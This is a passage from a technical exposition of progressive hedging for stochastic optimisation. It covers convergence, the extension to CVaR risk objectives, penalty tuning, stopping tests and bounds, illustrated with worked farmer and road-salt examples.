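|x̄ − x*|² + (1/r²) Σ p_s |w_s − w_s*|²,

where the stars mark the solution that the algorithm is approaching. This sum falls in every round until it reaches zero. For the town it starts at 2² + 12²/4 = 40, and is then 14.5, 5 and 1.66 after the first three rounds.

The plan itself can get worse in some rounds, even though the theorem holds. If the town starts from the correct order of 8 with prices of zero, the first round gives answers of 5 and 9.5, and the common order moves to 7.25. The sum still falls, from 36 to 14.6, because the prices improve by more than the plan gets worse. A rise in expected cost for a round or two therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the program has a bug.

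### How fast it converges

Convergence is linear if the distance to the solution, the square root of the sum above, falls by at least a fixed proportion in every round. Rockafellar and Wets prove linear convergence for problems with linear constraints and linear or convex quadratic costs, if the optimal plan and the final prices are both unique. The town's problem meets these conditions, and with r = 2 each round leaves at most 64% of the distance, so cutting the distance to a tenth takes at most six rounds.

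The farmer's problem does not qualify, because its prices are not unique. Adding 10 to all three prices in a bad year and subtracting 10 from all three in a good year gives prices that work just as well, since the farmer plants all 500 acres in any case. Zhang, Yang and Sun (2026) cover such problems in *A Variable-metric Inexact Progressive Hedging Algorithm with a Lagged Stopping Criterion*, where they prove a linear rate under metric subregularity. This condition says that, near a solution, the distance to the set of solutions is at most a constant times the error in the optimality conditions. Linear problems always satisfy it. The result is limited in practice, because it applies only once the algorithm is close to a solution, and the proportion removed per round may be tiny.

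Solving every scenario to full accuracy in early rounds wastes computation, because the multipliers are still wrong. The convergence results still hold for approximate solutions if the errors shrink fast enough, but a schedule of tolerances is hard to choose in advance. Zhang and colleagues instead set each scenario's tolerance from the progress made in the previous round. On synthetic problems, their method was faster on average than solving every scenario exactly or using the other approximate methods they tested.

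Rockafellar and Wets had no substantial results for nonconvex problems. Rockafellar later described a modified algorithm that converges if it starts near a solution that satisfies certain second-order conditions. When decisions must be whole numbers, progressive hedging is a heuristic.

### The link to proximal and splitting methods

The proximal point method minimises a convex function in steps, adding at each step a quadratic penalty on the distance from the last answer. No step moves the answer further from a solution. Rockafellar and Wets prove their theorem by showing that progressive hedging is this method applied to the plan and the prices together. In each round, the method solves for a saddle point, which is a minimum over plans and a maximum over prices, with a penalty of strength r on moving the plan and 1/r on moving the prices. A small r therefore lets the plan move quickly and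 the prices slowly, and a large r does the reverse.

Douglas–Rachford splitting minimises the sum of two functions by taking a proximal step on each in turn. *Douglas-Rachford splitting method for nonconvex stochastic optimal control* (Caffier, Malisani and Pfeiffer, 2026) applies it to scenario problems. The first function is the expected cost, so its step solves the scenarios separately. The second is zero if the decisions satisfy their constraints, including nonanticipativity, and infinite otherwise. If nonanticipativity is the only constraint in the second function, the proximal step on that function is the averaging in step 2.

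Bareilles and colleagues derive progressive hedging from this method line by line, with a step size of 1/r. In the notation used here, Douglas–Rachford keeps one number, x̄ − w_s/r, per scenario for each decision. After the town's first round these numbers are 9 and 4. Their average, 6.5, is the common order. Their deviations from it are 2.5 and −2.5, and multiplying these by −r gives the prices, −5 and 5. The sum in the convergence theorem is the squared distance between the full list of such numbers and its final value. *Monotone Operator Theory in Convex Optimization* (2018) explains that Douglas–Rachford is itself a proximal point method, so the two accounts of the algorithm are consistent.

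Because of this connection, improvements to splitting methods carry over to scenario problems. The basic algorithm can't average the solutions until the slowest scenario is solved. Bareilles and colleagues use results on randomised splitting to solve one randomly chosen scenario at a time and update immediately. Their version needs more updates than the original needs rounds, but each update solves one scenario problem instead of S, and the total number solved is usually smaller. In *Projective Hedging Algorithms for Distributed Optimization under Uncertainty*, Eckstein, Watson and Woodruff (2018) derive a similar algorithm from a different splitting method. It provably converges on convex problems when processors work without waiting for each other.

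### Why the objective must be a sum over scenarios

With x̄ and the prices fixed, one round minimises

Σ p_s [ f_s(x_s) + w_s·x_s + (r/2)|x_s − x̄|² ].

Each bracket contains the variables of only one scenario, so minimising each bracket separately minimises the whole sum. This works because Rockafellar and Wets penalise each answer's distance from the previous round's average, which is already known. The standard augmented Lagrangian, which also combines prices with a quadratic penalty, would use the average of the current answers. That average depends on every scenario, so the problem would no longer split.

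The original objective must split in the same way, with one term per scenario. Expected cost splits like this, but CVaR written as an average over the tail does not, because a scenario's weight depends on how its cost compares with the others. In the list of costs 1, 2 and 6 at α = 0.5, half of the scenario that costs 2 belongs to the tail. If the cost of 6 fell to 1.5, all of the scenario that costs 2 would belong to the tail, although nothing about it had changed. Someone solving that scenario alone cannot tell which case applies. Rockafellar (2017), in *Solving Stochastic Programming Problems with Risk Measures by Progressive Hedging*, removes this obstacle with the minimisation formula for CVaR, which is a sum over scenarios if the threshold y becomes one more first-stage decision.

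## Progressive hedging with a CVaR objective

If the minimisation formula for CVaR takes the place of expected cost, one round of progressive hedging becomes the problem

minimise over y and every x_s:  Σ p_s [ y + max(0, f_s(x_s) − y)/(1 − α) + w_s·x_s + (r/2)|x_s − x̄|² ].

Each scenario now has its own bracket, but all the brackets contain the same y, so the scenarios still can't be solved separately. A planner could fix y and adjust it between runs, but each trial value would need a full run of progressive hedging.

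### The threshold as one more first-stage decision

Rockafellar solves this by treating y like the farmer's acreages, which progressive hedging already brings into agreement. Each scenario gets its own copy y_s and a multiplier u_s, the price on disagreement about the threshold. (Rockafellar writes them as y(ξ) and u(ξ), where ξ is the scenario.)

A round starts with a common plan x̄, a common threshold ȳ and the multipliers w_s and u_s, and has the same three steps as before:

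1. For each scenario, minimise over y and x, under that scenario's constraints,
 y + max(0, f_s(x) − y)/(1 − α) + u_s y + (r/2)(y − ȳ)² + w_s·x + (r/2)|x − x̄|².
 Call the answers y_s and x_s.
2. Replace x̄ with the average of the x_s, and ȳ with Σ p_s y_s.
3. Add r(x_s − x̄) to w_s and r(y_s − ȳ) to u_s, using the new averages.

The multipliers u start with an average of zero and keep it, for the same reason as the prices w.

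The maximum in step 1 has a corner, and many solvers do not accept functions with corners. Replacing the maximum with the excess variable from the linear rewrite removes the corner. The excess is a last-stage decision, so its value can differ between scenarios. In the farmer example, each year's problem grows from 9 variables to 11 and remains a quadratic program with linear constraints.

Existing progressive hedging code needs no new algorithm, because only the scenario models change. mpi-sppy adds the two variables to each scenario model and runs any of its usual methods. It also keeps the original cost on the model, so a user can still report the expected cost of a cautious plan. Bareilles and colleagues point out that their randomised version, which solves one scenario at a time, also handles CVaR for the same reason.

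### Convergence

The new problem is an ordinary expected-cost problem with one extra decision, and it is still convex, because max(0, f_s(x) − y) is convex in x and y together whenever f_s is convex. Rockafellar and Wets's theorem therefore applies directly. In the version that Rockafellar published in 2018, if some plan has the lowest CVaR, then x̄ converges to such a plan, ȳ to a matching threshold, and the multipliers to final values. The quantity that falls from round to round is

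|x̄ − x*|² + (ȳ − y*)² + (1/r²) Σ p_s [ (u_s − u_s*)² + |w_s − w_s*|² ].

The theorem as stated assumes only that a solution exists, but final multipliers must exist as well. *A Block-Activated Decomposition Algorithm for Multi-Stage Stochastic Variational Inequalities* (Bùi, 2025) supplies the missing condition, the constraint qualification from the risk-neutral case. Adding the threshold does not make this condition harder to meet, because the threshold can take any value.

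The results on speed carry over only partly. Sun and colleagues give a linear rate when the constraints are linear and each scenario's objective is piecewise quadratic, meaning that the decision space can be divided into flat-sided regions on each of which the objective is quadratic or linear. Under CVaR, linear costs still meet this condition, but quadratic costs do not, because the boundary where overruns begin, f_s(x) = y, is curved. This result therefore guarantees a linear rate for the town's salt problem with expected cost, but not with CVaR.

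### How the threshold moves in one scenario

To see what the extra variable does, hold the plan fixed, so that the scenario has a known cost f. What remains of step 1 is to choose y to minimise

y + max(0, f − y)/(1 − α) + u y + (r/2)(y − ȳ)².

If y is above f there is no overrun, and the slope is 1 + u + r(y − ȳ). This is zero at y = ȳ − (1 + u)/r. If y is below f, raising it by 1 also saves 1/(1 − α) in overruns. Since 1/(1 − α) − 1 = α/(1 − α), the slope is then u − α/(1 − α) + r(y − ȳ), which is zero at y = ȳ + (α/(1 − α) − u)/r. The scenario's answer is therefore as follows:

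- Move down from ȳ by (1 + u)/r, if the result is still above f.
- Move up from ȳ by (α/(1 − α) − u)/r, if the result is still below f.
- Otherwise, stop at f.

A negative move goes in the opposite direction. The "up" point is always higher than the "down" point, by 1/((1 − α)r), so the first two cases cannot both apply. Equivalently, y_s is the scenario's cost clipped to the interval between these two points.

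At α = 0.95 with u = 0, a scenario's threshold can rise by 19/r in one round but fall by only 1/r. Progressive hedging therefore corrects a starting threshold below all the costs much faster than one above them. If costs are in the thousands and r is 1, starting above them can make a run extremely slow.

### A run worked by hand

Take the costs 1, 2 and 6 again, each with probability 1/3, with α = 0.5 and r = 1. There is no plan to choose, so the algorithm only has to find the threshold, which should be 2. The "down" point is ȳ − 1 − u and the "up" point is ȳ + 1 − u. Starting from zero:

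| Round | Answers y_s for costs 1, 2, 6 | Common y | Multipliers u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.667 | −0.667, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 3 | 1.333, 2, 2.333 | 1.889 | −1.222, 0.444, 0.778 |
| 4 | 2.111, 2, 2.111 | 2.074 | −1.185, 0.370, 0.815 |
| 5 | 2.259, 2, 2.259 | 2.173 | −1.099, 0.198, 0.901 |
| 6 | 2.272, 2, 2.272 | 2.181 | −1.008, 0.016, 0.992 |
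| Limit | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | −1, 0, 1 |

All three cases occur in round 3, which starts from a common y of 1.667. In the scenario with cost 1, y falls by 0.333 to 1.333, which is still above the cost. In the scenario with cost 6, y rises by 0.667 to 2.333. In the scenario with cost 2, y could also rise to 2.333, but that would exceed the cost, so it stops at 2.

The common threshold then overshoots. It peaks at 2.181 in round 6, drops below 2 in round 9, and stays within 0.01 of the right answer from round 18. Such oscillation is not a sign of a fault, because the quantity in the convergence theorem falls throughout, from 4.667 at the start to 1.667, 0.333 and 0.111, and after that by exactly a third in every round.

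The limit of y is not always VaR. At α = 2/3, VaR is 2, but any y from 2 to 6 minimises the formula. The same start leads to y = 206/81, or about 2.543, after five rounds. The multipliers are then exactly −1, −1 and 2, and nothing changes afterwards. A different start could lead to a different y.

### Reading the multipliers as scenario weights

When the run has converged, all the copies equal ȳ and the penalty terms vanish. The slope conditions above then say what each multiplier must be:

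- If the scenario costs less than the threshold, 1 + u_s = 0.
- If it costs more, 1 + u_s = 1/(1 − α).
- If it costs exactly the threshold, 1 + u_s lies somewhere between these two values.

Because the u_s average to zero, the numbers 1 + u_s average to 1. These are the conditions on the scenario weights in the dual form of CVaR. So at the solution

q_s = 1 + u_s.

In the worked run, the multipliers' limits of −1, 0 and 1 give weights of 0, 1 and 2, the same weights that produced 14/3 in the dual form. The final multipliers therefore show which scenarios the plan guards against, without sorting the costs.

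For the farmer at α = 0.8, the final multipliers are 2 for the bad year and −1 for each of the others, so the bad year has a weight of 3 and the others have none. At α = 1/3, the multipliers are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. In a blended objective with weight β on CVaR, the terms in y are β times larger, and the weight of scenario s becomes q_s = 1 + u_s/β. With β = 2 and α = 0.8, the farmer's multipliers are 4, −2 and −2. Omitting the division by β would give the bad year a weight of 5 instead of 3.

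During a run, 1 + u_s can fall outside the permitted range, as it does for the first scenario in rounds 3 to 6 of the table. A better provisional weight is 1 + u_s + r(y_s − ȳ), with u_s and ȳ taken from before the update. The slope conditions keep it between 0 and 1/(1 − α) in every round. Averaging it over the scenarios also shows what drives the common threshold:

new ȳ = old ȳ + (average weight − 1)/r.

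In round 1 each of the three scenarios costs at least as much as its answer and has a weight of 2, so the average weight is 2 and the threshold rises by 1. Roughly, the threshold rises when more than 1 − α of the probability lies above it and falls when less does.

At α = 0 every scenario weight is 1, so every final u_s is zero. If the run also starts with u = 0 and with ȳ no higher than any possible cost, the threshold never changes. The first two terms of step 1 then add up to f_s(x), and each round matches ordinary progressive hedging, so the planner can drop y. For the farmer, any starting ȳ at or below −167,667 works. With a higher starting ȳ, the early rounds differ, but the limit is still a risk-neutral plan. Comparing the versions with and without y at α = 0 is a quick way to test new code.

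### When the plan moves as well

When the plan must be chosen along with the threshold, the two affect each other inside each scenario. The town ordering road salt pays (x − 2)² in a mild winter and 3(x − 10)² in a severe one, and the two winters are equally likely. At α = 0.5 the tail has probability 0.5, the same as each winter, so CVaR is the larger of the two costs.

The two costs are equal at the best order, about 7.07 truckloads, which costs 25.7 in either winter. The risk-neutral order of 8 costs 36 in a mild winter and 12 in a severe one. The cautious town orders less salt than the risk-neutral one because its worst case is a large surplus rather than a shortage.

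The final weights are 1.268 for the mild winter and 0.732 for the severe one. Since the costs tie, any two weights that average 1 would give the same CVaR for this order, so the weights depend on how the costs change with the order. At 7.07 truckloads, one more truckload adds about 10.14 to the cost of a mild winter and saves about 17.57 in a severe one. Of these pairs, only 1.268 and 0.732 make the two effects cancel, since 1.268 × 10.14 and 0.732 × 17.57 are both 12.86. The final prices w are −12.86 and 12.86.

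When no constraint binds, w_s equals minus q_s times the slope of the scenario's cost. A scenario outside the tail has a weight q_s of zero, so its w_s is also zero. Under pure CVaR, information that would improve the plan only in good years therefore has no value. This is another form of the indifference to good outcomes that a blend corrects.

Solving a scenario for x and y together is easier than it looks. Bùi proves a version of the three-case rule that includes the plan, and it reduces the extra work to a search for one number, the scenario's weight q. For a trial value of q between 0 and 1/(1 − α), minimise

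q f_s(x) + w_s·x + (r/2)|x − x̄|²,

and compare the resulting cost with the threshold ȳ − (1 + u_s − q)/r. Raising q lowers the cost and raises the threshold, so bisection finds the point where they meet. If the cost is already below the threshold at q = 0, the weight is 0; if it is still above at the maximum, the weight is the maximum. A program that can solve the ordinary scenario problem with its cost rescaled can solve this one.

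For example, suppose the town starts with x̄ = 6, ȳ = 20, r = 2 and all multipliers at zero. Setting q = 0 gives a threshold of 19.5. A mild winter costs 16 at 6 truckloads, which is below this threshold, so its weight is zero, its order stays at 6 and its threshold is 19.5. A severe winter costs 48 at 6 truckloads, which is above the threshold, so its order rises until its cost equals its threshold. This happens at q = 0.188, with an order of 7.44 and a cost of 19.59. The order does not move further towards the severe winter's ideal of 10, because reducing the cost below the threshold brings no further benefit.

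The average order is 6.72 and the average threshold is 19.55. The threshold has moved away from its final value of 25.7 because each winter can still stay within it with its own order. Both winters start to exceed the threshold and push it up only after the prices have pulled the two orders together.

Bùi objects that the scenario problems still take a lot of computation, since Rockafellar's algorithm must solve a constrained problem for every scenario in every round. Bùi's method handles a scenario's cost function and its constraints in separate, simpler steps, and it can update only some of the scenarios in each round. It was tested on ten random equilibrium problems with 2,000 scenarios, with every scenario updated in each round. Its median running time was 141 seconds, compared with 423 for progressive hedging, although it needed over three times as many rounds. None of these problems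 involved CVaR, so it is untested whether the method is also faster for CVaR.

### How many more rounds CVaR takes

Rockafellar's paper contained no experiments. Sun and colleagues, whose first version also dates from 2017, supplied some early ones, comparing expected cost with CVaR at α = 0.5. In one set they generated random two-stage linear problems with 20 scenarios, ten for each size, and averaged the results:

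| Variables in each stage | Rounds, expected cost | Rounds, CVaR | Seconds, expected cost | Seconds, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 245 | 24 | 157 |
| 20 | 38 | 215 | 45 | 244 |
| 30 | 38 | 252 | 78 | 440 |
| 50 | 34 | 253 | 128 | 880 |

Progressive hedging took about six to seven times as many rounds with the CVaR objective as with expected cost. A round took about the same time under both objectives, 3.8 seconds for expected cost and 3.5 for CVaR at the largest size, so the extra variables added almost no time per round and the slowdown came entirely from the number of rounds.

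The difference was much smaller in their other test, in which an airline sells economy seats on one flight before it knows the demand for more expensive seats. With 4 scenarios the algorithm took 19 rounds for expected cost and 29 for CVaR, and with 100 scenarios it took 39 and 45. The experiments don't establish why the difference was smaller. The airline problem has only one first-stage decision, but that can't be the whole explanation, because increasing the number of variables from 10 to 50 in the random problems barely changed the number of rounds.

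The same tables list an optimal value for each objective. For the airline with 100 scenarios, these are −430.4 for expected cost and −423.7 for CVaR. Sun and colleagues present the difference as the price of caution, but it is the difference between the mean cost of one plan and the CVaR of another. CVaR is never lower than the mean, so a gap would appear even if both objectives led to the same plan. Measuring the price of caution would require the mean cost of both plans, as in the farmer's table.

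Rockafellar and Uryasev (2019), in *Minimizing Buffered Probability of Exceedance by Progressive Hedging*, ran the CVaR algorithm on a portfolio of ten assets, with r = 1. It took 1,899 rounds with 30 scenarios at α = 0.724, and 1,621 rounds with 100 scenarios at α = 0.8. The answers agreed with a direct solver's to at least four decimal places, but the method was very slow for a problem with 11 first-stage variables.

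The scale of the costs is a likely reason. Losses in this problem are a few hundredths, so the copies of y differ by about that much, and with r = 1 each round changes the multipliers by a similar amount. At α = 0.8, the multiplier of a scenario fully inside the tail must rise from 0 to 4, which takes a hundred rounds or more at that rate, even if it never overshoots. The choice of r therefore probably affects the number of rounds in these tests as much as any difficulty in CVaR itself.

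### Other measures of risk

The device works for any risk measure with a formula of the same shape,

R(X) = the minimum over y of  y + E[v(X − y)],

where v is a convex function that never decreases, with v(0) = 0 and v(x) > x everywhere else. CVaR is the case v(x) = max(0, x)/(1 − α). For another measure, Rockafellar simply puts its v in place of the overrun term in step 1. The multipliers keep their meaning too. If v is smooth, 1 + u_s equals its slope at f_s − y, so a scenario's weight rises gradually with its cost instead of jumping from zero to the maximum. One such function that Sun and colleagues mention is v(x) = −log(1 − x), whose slope grows without limit as the overrun approaches 1.

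In mixed CVaR, each level's threshold becomes a first-stage decision with its own copies and multipliers, and a scenario's total weight is 1 plus the sum of its multipliers. For costs of 1, 2 and 6, the weights are 0, 1 and 2 at level 0.5, and 0, 0 and 3 at level 0.75. An equal mixture of the two levels therefore has weights of 0, 0.5 and 2.5 and a value of 5.333. Rockafellar notes that such mixtures can approximate any spectral risk measure as closely as desired. In a spectral risk measure, the planner chooses a curve of weights that rises from the best outcomes to the worst.

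A blend of expected cost and one CVaR needs only one threshold. Sun and colleagues define it by a lower limit γ₂ and an upper limit γ₁ on the scenario weights, with 0 ≤ γ₂ < 1 < γ₁. Their general formula for it leaves out a factor. The correct version is

γ₂ × expected cost + (1 − γ₂) × CVaR at level (γ₁ − 1)/(γ₁ − γ₂).

For costs of 1, 2 and 6, with weights limited to between 0.5 and 2, the highest reweighted average is 4.5, from weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The correct formula also gives 4.5 (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6), but the printed one gives 5.5. The same paper includes the missing factor in a later special case.

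Rockafellar and Uryasev extend the method to the buffered probability of exceedance, which is the share of worst outcomes whose average cost equals a limit τ. The planner fixes τ and minimises this share, instead of fixing the share and minimising its average cost. The share is 1 − α for the level α at which CVaR equals τ. For the costs 1, 2 and 6 and a limit of 14/3, it is 0.5, while the ordinary probability of exceeding the limit is 1/3. In their example from the United States, 4% of hurricanes that make landfall cause more than $50 billion of damage, but the worst 10% cause $50 billion on average. The buffered figure is higher because it accounts for how far the worst storms exceed the limit.

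The buffered probability has a formula with an auxiliary number z in place of y:

the minimum over z ≥ 0 of  E[max(0, z(X − τ) + 1)].

In the example, the best z is 3/8, which makes the three terms 0, 0 and 1.5 and their average 0.5. When there is also a plan x to choose, z multiplies the plan's cost, and the problem is no longer convex in z and x together. Rockafellar and Uryasev restore convexity by optimising over z and the product zx instead. This substitution needs a few conditions, including that no plan keeps every scenario within the limit, since the probability would then be zero.

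On the same portfolio data, with between 10 and 1,000 scenarios, the buffered version converged in four to seven rounds. Where the matching CVaR problem was also solved, the two optima agreed: with 100 scenarios, the lowest CVaR at α = 0.8 was −0.0165, and the lowest buffered probability for a limit of −0.0165 was 0.2. The CVaR version took more than 1,600 rounds, but both versions used r = 1, which was not tuned for CVaR, so the difference is weak evidence about which problem is harder. A planner who has a natural cost limit could reasonably try the buffered version first.

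Collado, Papp and Ruszczyński, in *Scenario decomposition of risk-averse multistage stochastic programming problems*, avoid the extra variable by constructing a family of risk-neutral approximations to the risk-averse problem and using them to separate the scenarios. The dual form suggests why this can work, since CVaR with fixed scenario weights is an ordinary expected cost.

### Constraints that link scenarios

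Progressive hedging assumes that each constraint involves only one scenario. A limit on CVaR or on average unmet demand breaks this assumption because it applies to a sum over all the scenarios.

Sun and colleagues adapt the algorithm by giving each scenario s an allowance a_s. If h_s is the amount by which scenario s exceeds the limit, the constraint is that the average of h_s is at most zero. Each scenario must keep h_s at or below a_s, and the allowances must average zero. For example, suppose unmet demand may average at most 2 units and is 0, 1 and 5 in three equally likely scenarios. Allowances of −2, −1 and 3 permit exactly these amounts, because the first two scenarios fall below the limit by a total of 3, which offsets the third scenario's excess.

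Every scenario pays the same price m per unit of allowance, with a quadratic penalty for moving away from its previous allowance. After each round the algorithm makes two updates:

- Subtract the average from all the allowances, so that they average zero again.
- Add r times that average to m.

For allowances, the algorithm keeps the differences between scenarios and applies a multiplier to the average. If the allowances together exceed the limit, the average is positive and the multiplier rises. For an ordinary decision such as an acreage, the algorithm instead keeps the average and applies multipliers to the differences.

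The final value of m is the shadow price of the limit, so for a limit on CVaR it equals the weight β in the matching blend. For the farmer who must earn 50,000 even in a bad year, m would converge to 1/12 and the method would reach the 156/94/250 plan.

The convergence proof still applies because allowances that average zero form a linear subspace, just as decisions that agree do. Zhang and colleagues describe a broader method, progressive decoupling, that replaces the agreement rule with any linear subspace. Sun and colleagues' convergence result requires, as before, either that all constraints be linear or that some common plan satisfy them with slack. The result also allows limits on other averages, as long as h_s is convex. However, their reported experiments cover only expected cost and CVaR as objectives. A planner who needs a limit should therefore check the first results against the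 extensive form on a short scenario list, or run a blend at several values of β to see whether the price m is plausible.

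## Setting the penalty and checking convergence

In a convex problem, progressive hedging reaches an optimal plan whatever the penalty r, but the penalty can decide whether it takes fifty rounds or fifty thousand. CVaR makes the choice harder, because the threshold y is an amount of money while the rest of the plan may be in acres or truckloads. mpi-sppy's developers show the effect on the farmer's problem with λ = 1, β = 2 and α = 0.8, where the optimum is −220,700:

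| Penalty | Result after up to 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 for every variable | 40% gap between the upper and lower bounds |
| Gradient-based rule | Optimum |
| Separation-based rule | Optimum |

Both successful rules use costs to compute a separate penalty for each variable.

### How far the threshold can move in one round

A weight of β on CVaR multiplies the terms in y by β. By the three-case rule for y, each scenario's answer then lies between ȳ − (β + u_s)/r and ȳ + (βα/(1 − α) − u_s)/r. The multipliers u average to zero, so they cancel when the algorithm averages the answers. In one round, the common threshold can therefore fall by at most

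β/r

and rise by at most

βα/((1 − α)r).

For the farmer with r = 1, these limits are 2 and 8 dollars.

If the first pass solves each year alone, each copy of y equals that year's hindsight cost, and the copies average −115,406. The correct threshold is −56,800, the cost of a bad year under the best plan. The threshold has to rise by 58,606, which takes at least 7,326 rounds at 8 dollars a round. It would probably take far longer, because the threshold rises by 8 only when every year's cost exceeds it. When only the bad year's cost does, that year contributes a rise of 8 and the other two each contribute a fall of 2, so the average rise is 1.33. At that rate, the run needs about 44,000 rounds.

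mpi-sppy's developers attribute the slow run to a penalty that is "far too small" for y. The algebra shows the opposite, since r is in the denominator of both limits. A user who took the warning literally and raised the penalty on y to 100 would cut the largest possible rise to 8 cents a round. Their practical advice is still sound, because the rules they recommend give y a much smaller penalty than 1.

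A better starting point still leaves a long run at r = 1. The best-mean plan costs −48,820 in a bad year, only 7,980 above the correct threshold. But the threshold can fall by at most 2 a round, so the run would need at least 3,990 rounds.

### Penalties based on costs

The separation-based rule comes from Jean-Paul Watson and David Woodruff. Naepels and Woodruff (2023), in *Gradient-based rho Parameter for Progressive Hedging*, give its formula as

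r = unit cost / max(1, average distance of the copies from their mean),

where the unit cost is the variable's coefficient in the objective and the distances come from the first pass. The first price update multiplies each copy's distance from the mean by r. With this r, the prices start at about the size of the unit cost, which is a reasonable guess at their final size.

For the farmer, the rule gives:

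| Variable | Unit cost | Average distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 150 | 32.6 acres | 4.6 |
| Corn | 230 | 21.5 acres | 10.7 |
| Sugar beets | 260 | 44.4 acres | 5.9 |
| Threshold y | 2 | 36,970 dollars | 0.000054 |

The penalty on y is about 1/18,500, so the threshold can now rise by up to 148,000 in a round. The first multipliers for y are 3.0, −0.2 and −2.8, close to their final values of 4, −2 and −2. With a penalty of 1, they would be 55,456, −3,194 and −52,261.

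The gradient-based rule divides the slope of each scenario's cost by that scenario's distance from the mean, then uses a setting between 0 and 1 to combine the results into one penalty. According to mpi-sppy's *Gradient-based rho*, 0 takes the smallest result, 0.5 the average and 1 the largest. The farmer test used 0.5, which by this formula gives y a penalty of about 0.00023. That is four times the other rule's value because the average year's copy lies close to the mean, but it is still small enough.

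A third rule in the software, described in mpi-sppy's *Rho Setting*, bases the penalty on the cost coefficient alone, without dividing by a distance. This would give y a penalty of 2, which is worse than a penalty of 1.

For y, the rule amounts to dividing β by the typical spread of the scenario costs, which can give a large penalty. Rockafellar and Uryasev's portfolio test took more than 1,600 rounds with r = 1. Its losses differed by a few hundredths and β was 1, so the rule would give a penalty in the tens without its minimum distance of 1, but only 1 with it. A penalty of 1, which was too large for the farmer, was therefore probably too small for the portfolio.

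Changing the units of y can also help. Measuring y in thousands of dollars shrinks the squared distance by a factor of a million, so the farmer's penalty becomes 54 instead of 0.000054, which is easier for a solver to handle alongside penalties of 5 or 10.

Every scenario that shares a decision must use the same penalty for it, whichever rule sets the penalty. mpi-sppy does not generally check this. Suppose the town ordering road salt used penalties of 1 for a mild winter and 3 for a severe one when updating its prices. After the first round's answers of 4 and 9, the prices would be −2.5 and 7.5. These do not average to zero, so they would change the expected cost of a common order. The separation-based rule meets the requirement for y, whose coefficient is β in every scenario, but may violate it for a first-stage decision whose unit cost varies between scenarios.

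### Agreement between the copies is not enough

A natural stopping test is to wait until the scenarios' answers agree. To see how this can fail, fix the farmer's plan at 100/100/300, so that only the threshold has to be found. The costs are −56,800, −117,500 and −147,000, and y starts at their mean, −107,100, with the multipliers from the first pass:

| Penalty on y | Largest disagreement after 10 rounds | Common y after 10 rounds | Common y after 40 rounds |
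|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −107,099.9 | −107,099.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −107,087 | −107,047 |
| 0.00006 | 5,557 | −62,357 | Within 14 of −56,800 |
| 0.000001 | 50,300 | −107,100 | −107,100 |

With a penalty of 1, the three copies of the threshold are exactly equal from the second round and then rise by 1.33 dollars a round. A convergence test that checked only whether the copies were equal would stop about 50,000 dollars from the answer. With a penalty of 0.00006, the copies still differ by thousands of dollars after ten rounds, but the threshold is already much closer to the answer.

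A penalty can also be too small. At 0.000001, each year returns its own cost for the first 49 rounds, because the multipliers grow too slowly to change any answer. In this case the common threshold stands still while the copies disagree. Neither measure is reliable alone, so the run should continue until both are small:

- the largest distance between a scenario's answer and the common plan, called the primal residual;
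- r times the change in the common plan since the last round, called the dual residual.

The same problem occurs without CVaR in a run in the JuMP tutorial. A seller buys stock at 2 a unit and sells it at 5, in ten scenarios with demand between 150 and 250. With r = 1 and a starting order of zero, each scenario's solution is 3 units above the last common order. After ten rounds the scenarios' orders agree to about 13 decimal places, but the common order is 30 and the optimal order is about 207. A test of agreement alone would have stopped the run in the first round, with an order of 3. The tutorial's two-part test, with a tolerance of 0.0001 on each residual, stops it after slightly more than 210 rounds.

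For y, it is safer to check the movement in dollars as well. Multiplying by a penalty of 0.00006 turns a move of 1,000 dollars into a residual of 0.06, which looks small next to residuals measured in acres. Naepels and Woodruff divide each disagreement by the common value to make variables comparable. This works for acreages but can fail for y, which may be close to zero when some scenarios make a profit and others a loss.

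### An upper bound from the current plan

Residuals show only whether the run has settled. Upper and lower bounds on the optimal objective are needed to judge how much a better plan could save.

Any plan the planner could carry out gives an upper bound. The calculation is the same as for a test on fresh scenarios, but uses the original ones. The planner fixes the first-stage plan without y, computes the expected cost and CVaR from the scenario costs, and combines them with the weights λ and β. For the farmer's 100/100/300 plan, the bound equals the optimum, −220,700.

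The planner should recompute CVaR because software that treats y as an ordinary first-stage decision may fix it along with the acreages. If y were still at −115,406, the same plan would score about −142,600, which is 35% worse than the optimum, even though the plan itself is optimal. This may explain much of the 40% gap in mpi-sppy's test, where the developers report that the bounds never close because y is stuck.

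The common plan may break some scenario's constraints or contain fractions where the model requires whole numbers. In that case, the planner can try each scenario's answer as the common plan, as one of mpi-sppy's procedures does, and keep the best result. The upper bound may not improve in every round, so the program should store the best plan found so far.

### A lower bound from the current prices

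Gade and colleagues (2016), in *Obtaining lower bounds from the progressive hedging algorithm for stochastic mixed-integer programs*, show how to get a lower bound in any round. With expected cost as the objective, keep the prices, drop the quadratic penalty, and minimise

f_s(x) + w_s·x

in each scenario separately. The probability-weighted average of these minimum values is never above the true optimum. To see why, put the optimal common plan into every scenario. Because the prices average to zero, they cancel, and the average is exactly the optimal cost. Letting each scenario choose its own plan can only lower it.

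Calculating this bound takes about as much work as one more round. For the town's salt order, with an optimal cost of 24, the bounds are:

| Round | Price in a severe winter | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 5 | 15.83 | 28.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 21.33 | 26 |
| 3 | 9.75 | 23.16 | 24.78 |
| 4 | 10.75 | 23.74 | 24.28 |

After four rounds, the town knows that its order of 7.625 truckloads costs at most 0.54 more than the best possible order, even though it doesn't know what the best order is.

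The argument fails if the prices don't average to zero. The faulty prices of −2.5 and 7.5 from the previous example would give a "lower bound" of 31.9, well above the true optimum of 24.

### Why the lower bound can be infinite under CVaR

With CVaR as the objective and β = 1, each scenario's problem for the lower bound is to minimise

y + max(0, f_s(x) − y)/(1 − α) + u_s y + w_s·x.

Nothing now keeps y near the common threshold. If y is large, raising it by 1 changes the total by 1 + u_s. If u_s is below −1, the total falls without limit as y rises. At the other end, lowering a very low y by 1 changes the total by α/(1 − α) − u_s, so the total falls without limit if u_s is above α/(1 − α). The lower bound is therefore finite only if every multiplier satisfies

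−1 ≤ u_s ≤ α/(1 − α).

For other values of β, both limits are multiplied by β.

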